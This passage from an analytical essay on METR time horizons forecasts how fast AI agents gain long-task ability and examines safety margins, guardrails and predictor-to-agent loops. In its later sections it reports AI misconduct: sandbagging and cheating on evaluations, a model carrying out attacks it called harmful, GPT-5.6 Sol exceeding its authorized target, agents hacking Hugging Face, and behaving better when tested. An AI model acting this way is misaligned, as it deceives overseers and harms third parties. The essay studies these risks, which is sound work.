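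### Measuring tasks by how long people take

An agent's success rate means little without some measure of how hard the tasks were. METR uses human working time, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

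$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when $t = H$. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

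The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate $s$:

$$t_s = H\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/b}$$

Suppose $H$ is 16 hours and $b$ is 0.86. The 80% horizon is then 3.2 hours and the 99% horizon is less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. But the difference matters for forecasts of harm, because a criminal who can try again after each failure can use a much less reliable model than one whose first mistake would lead to an arrest.

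A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin flip. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin flip, eight attempts would produce at least one success on nearly all of them:

$$1 - 0.5^8 \approx 99.6\%$$

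With a split into thirds, and a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group, the figure is much lower:

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - 0.5^8\right) \approx 66.5\%$$

Repeated attempts therefore help less than the average suggests. But a model may already be completely reliable at some tasks near its 50% horizon, and a harmful task could be one of them.

### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish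 tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

METR (2026) had re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with an enlarged set of tasks, and found a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the time it takes to get from 16 hours to 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, is

$$131 \times \log_2\frac{160}{16} \approx 435 \text{ days}$$

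Now suppose that a better harness or some additional training triples the horizon at once. This is worth

$$131 \times \log_2 3 \approx 208 \text{ days}$$

so the remaining wait falls to about 227 days. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Days to reach 160 hours | Days after a one-time threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 7 months, the trend since 2019 | 708 | 370 |
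| 16 hours | 131 days | 435 | 227 |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 220 | 46 |

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, a threefold gain would raise it to about 120 hours, and growth at the trend rate would then take it to 160 hours in about six weeks.

The factor of three is an assumption, but gains of this size have happened. In the study by Pimpale and colleagues, a better harness nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on software problems. On the curve above, with the same $b$, that is equivalent to a horizon about four times as long. Newer models gain much less from a better harness on those problems, so the factor may now be smaller for ordinary software work. It could still be large for tasks that developers haven't trained their models to do.

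### Why the gap is not a safety margin

The gap may not be a reliable safety margin, even when a model can explain an attack but can't carry it out. If the model already has the knowledge, closing the gap may not take a larger model or any scientific advance. For the fast system JEV, a few lines of code that applied the rules to its own answers were enough.

People other than the developer can also close the gap between what a model can predict and what it can bring about. Users keep building better harnesses after release, and if the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further. The model's ability then grows beyond what the developer measured in testing.

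How quickly a gap could close depends on its cause, so forecasters need to know the cause as well as the size. If a poor harness causes the gap, better elicitation can remove it within days. Better prompting may not fix wrong knowledge, like the incorrect DNA sequences in the biology trial. If the obstacle is a person's manual skill, improving the model may help only a little.

Developers can allow for future gains by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. If they test every six months and the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about 2.6-fold between tests. With a possible threefold gain from elicitation, the total is

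$$2^{182.5/131} \times 3 \approx 7.9$$

A company that wanted a warning before any model reached 160 hours would therefore have to act at about 20 hours. The early Claude Mythos Preview was already close to 20 hours in March. But 160 hours is only an example, and nobody has established what horizon would make a model dangerous.

A larger buffer gives more false alarms, so improving the tests is also worthwhile. METR first runs each new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a separate set and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Reviewers also look for cheating, which would inflate the measured horizon.

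A harder problem is that a model might perform badly on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The review works only if the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, and outsiders can't fully verify a company's assurances.

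### Wide intervals and a steadier trend

Horizon estimates have become less precise as evaluators have run out of tasks that challenge the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the horizon doubles every 131 days, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 477 days, which is longer than growing from 16 to 160 hours would take.

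The human times are uncertain too, so in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

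Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons came from this range, where difficulty barely increases. Outside it, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time, so the 435 days is a reasonable extrapolation if the pattern continues for tasks that take weeks.

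Forecasters disagreed about whether the pace would last. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, argued that rapid growth in reinforcement learning had roughly doubled the speed of progress. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training made up a large share of computing costs and could no longer grow so fast. Commenters on the post pointed out that 80% horizons had grown less abruptly than 50% horizons. The 3.6 months reported in November suggest that the slowdown hadn't arrived by then.

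Cotra's forecast shows the risk of the opposite error, underestimating progress. In January, Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of about a work week in November would be near the top of the January range.

### What a long horizon leaves out

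METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score automatically, unlike much real work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

The people METR pays are also new to each project. Wiblin suggests that someone who knows the software well might do some of these tasks in a tenth of the time. Measured against that person, a model's 16-hour horizon would shrink to 1.6 hours, and a tenfold difference again corresponds to 435 days of the trend. However, the newcomer is the better comparison for some kinds of harm, such as breaking into an unfamiliar network.

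A short horizon doesn't rule out large-scale harm. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many copies of a model could share the work. Copies might split up a campaign of fraudulent messages the same way. The horizon is most informative about plans whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as keeping control of a computer network while its owners try to take it back.

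OpenAI's internal records cover less tidy work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reports that its agents, working without help, completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running trained models.

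*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from data like these that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam estimated each model's 80% horizon on METR's scale from its Epoch Capabilities Index score. The results were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. An estimate for September's best models was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than the larger ones implied by these September figures, because they compare the same models on both sides.

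Some of this difference may come from tasks that no one could complete. Naam discusses this objection, and a short calculation shows why it matters so much at 80% success. Suppose that 15% of employees' requests are impossible as stated. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would need to complete

$$\frac{0.80}{0.85} \approx 94\%$$

of the possible ones. In the earlier example, where the 50% horizon was 16 hours, the apparent 80% horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to about 38 minutes. If 20% of the requests were impossible, even a nearly perfect agent would have no 80% horizon at all. With 15%, impossible tasks would account for a factor of about 5, so most of a 33-fold difference would still need another explanation, such as missing context or vague instructions.

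### A lasting obstacle or a temporary lag

Some people expect models to keep doing better on tidy tests than on real work. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each result, as it can with code or mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to confirm. Wiblin thinks AI performance on long, messy tasks like this could lag many years behind its performance in software engineering.

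For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models struggled with judgment when Epoch AI tested them on its own work, too.

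Others think further training will close the gap. On the evaluation-design tasks, METR rated the best models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people thought agents would need a fundamental advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, before they were useful. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial software projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, no such advance had occurred, and the models had become reliable enough at each step that their errors no longer ruined most long tasks.

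OpenAI's figures also fit this view better than Naam's conclusion suggests. On the curve used above, an increase in success from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length implies that the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months. That is a doubling roughly every 121 days, close to METR's 131. If this is right, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research is much shorter than the one for METR's tasks but is growing about as fast. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, where impossible tasks have the largest effect.

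This calculation is rough because it assumes a particular shape for the curve, and because employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. They may have learned to choose tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or started assigning harder ones, which would hide some of it.

A constant ratio between two growing horizons means a constant delay. If the horizon on real work stays at a tenth of the horizon on tests, and both double every 131 days, real work reaches any given level 435 days after the tests do. A forecaster who expects a lasting obstacle has to show that the ratio will keep growing, and the evidence for this so far covers less than a year at two companies.

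Some dangerous tasks are messier than others. It is easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer, so developers can train models on that step much as they train them on ordinary coding. Deceiving an organization for months or running a secret laboratory gives slower and less certain feedback. The gap could therefore close for some dangerous abilities years before others, and an average over all kinds of work would be a poor guide to the earliest ones.

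### Building predictors that do not act

If a system can predict outcomes without being able to bring them about, developers might deliberately build systems that only predict. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty. The researchers would train the system to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people, and would give it no goals of its own.

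Such a system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm. If the probability is too high, ordinary software would block the action. On this view, the gap between prediction and control is worth preserving.

The main objection is that a simple loop can turn a predictor into an agent. A program lists possible actions and asks the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal $G$ in the present situation $x$. It then carries out the best one and repeats:

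$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(G \mid \text{do}(a), x)$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ means that the program takes action $a$, rather than learning that someone took it. The predictor and the loop together pursue $G$, although the predictor alone has no goal.

How well this would work depends on what the predictor can estimate. With 10 possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are $10^{100}$ complete plans, far too many to check. But if the predictor can estimate the chance of eventual success after a single action, assuming the loop keeps choosing actions the same way, the program needs only 10 estimates per step, or 1,000 in all. Estimating this chance is much harder than predicting an action's immediate result, because it depends on every later choice.

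Giving agents predictions has had mixed results. A perfect simulator didn't help most agents, but fixed procedures for using rough predictions did help machine-learning agents. So a predictor doesn't automatically become a good agent, but turning it into one takes ordinary engineering that many people know how to do.

Language models began as systems that predict text, and developers turned them into agents by running them in a loop and training them further. The earliest models on METR's chart, from 2019, were very weak agents, but their successors' time horizons grew to hours within about six years.

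The objection doesn't make the proposal useless. A laboratory that controls its own predictor can choose not to build the loop, and a guardrail could still reduce the risk from agents that other people build. But the safety would then come from that choice and from keeping the predictor secure, rather than from any inability in the predictor. The guardrail's threshold would also have to be very low. If it allowed a 0.1% chance of serious harm at every step, an agent that took 1,000 independent steps at that limit would cause harm at least once with a probability of

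$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

### Models that cannot and models that do not

An AI system may cause no harm because it can't or because it behaves well, and these reasons lead to different forecasts. Inability tends to disappear as models become more capable, while good conduct could last or even improve, but only if training reliably produces it.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. However, METR called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out such misalignment, and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

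A judgment that rests on limited capabilities soon goes out of date. At 131 days per doubling, time horizons would have doubled between the beginning of July and early November. METR's study of research at Anthropic found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which makes it more urgent to update the judgment.

Asking a model about right and wrong is no substitute for measuring what it does. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 often called an attack harmful when asked and still carried one out. This resembles a gap between knowing and doing, but the model was able to act, and the danger came from its doing so. Such cases would be more serious if models could carry out more of what they can explain.

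A model's capability is also not a simple guide to how it will behave. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their instructions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the result may be a better guide to similar situations than to new ones. A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.
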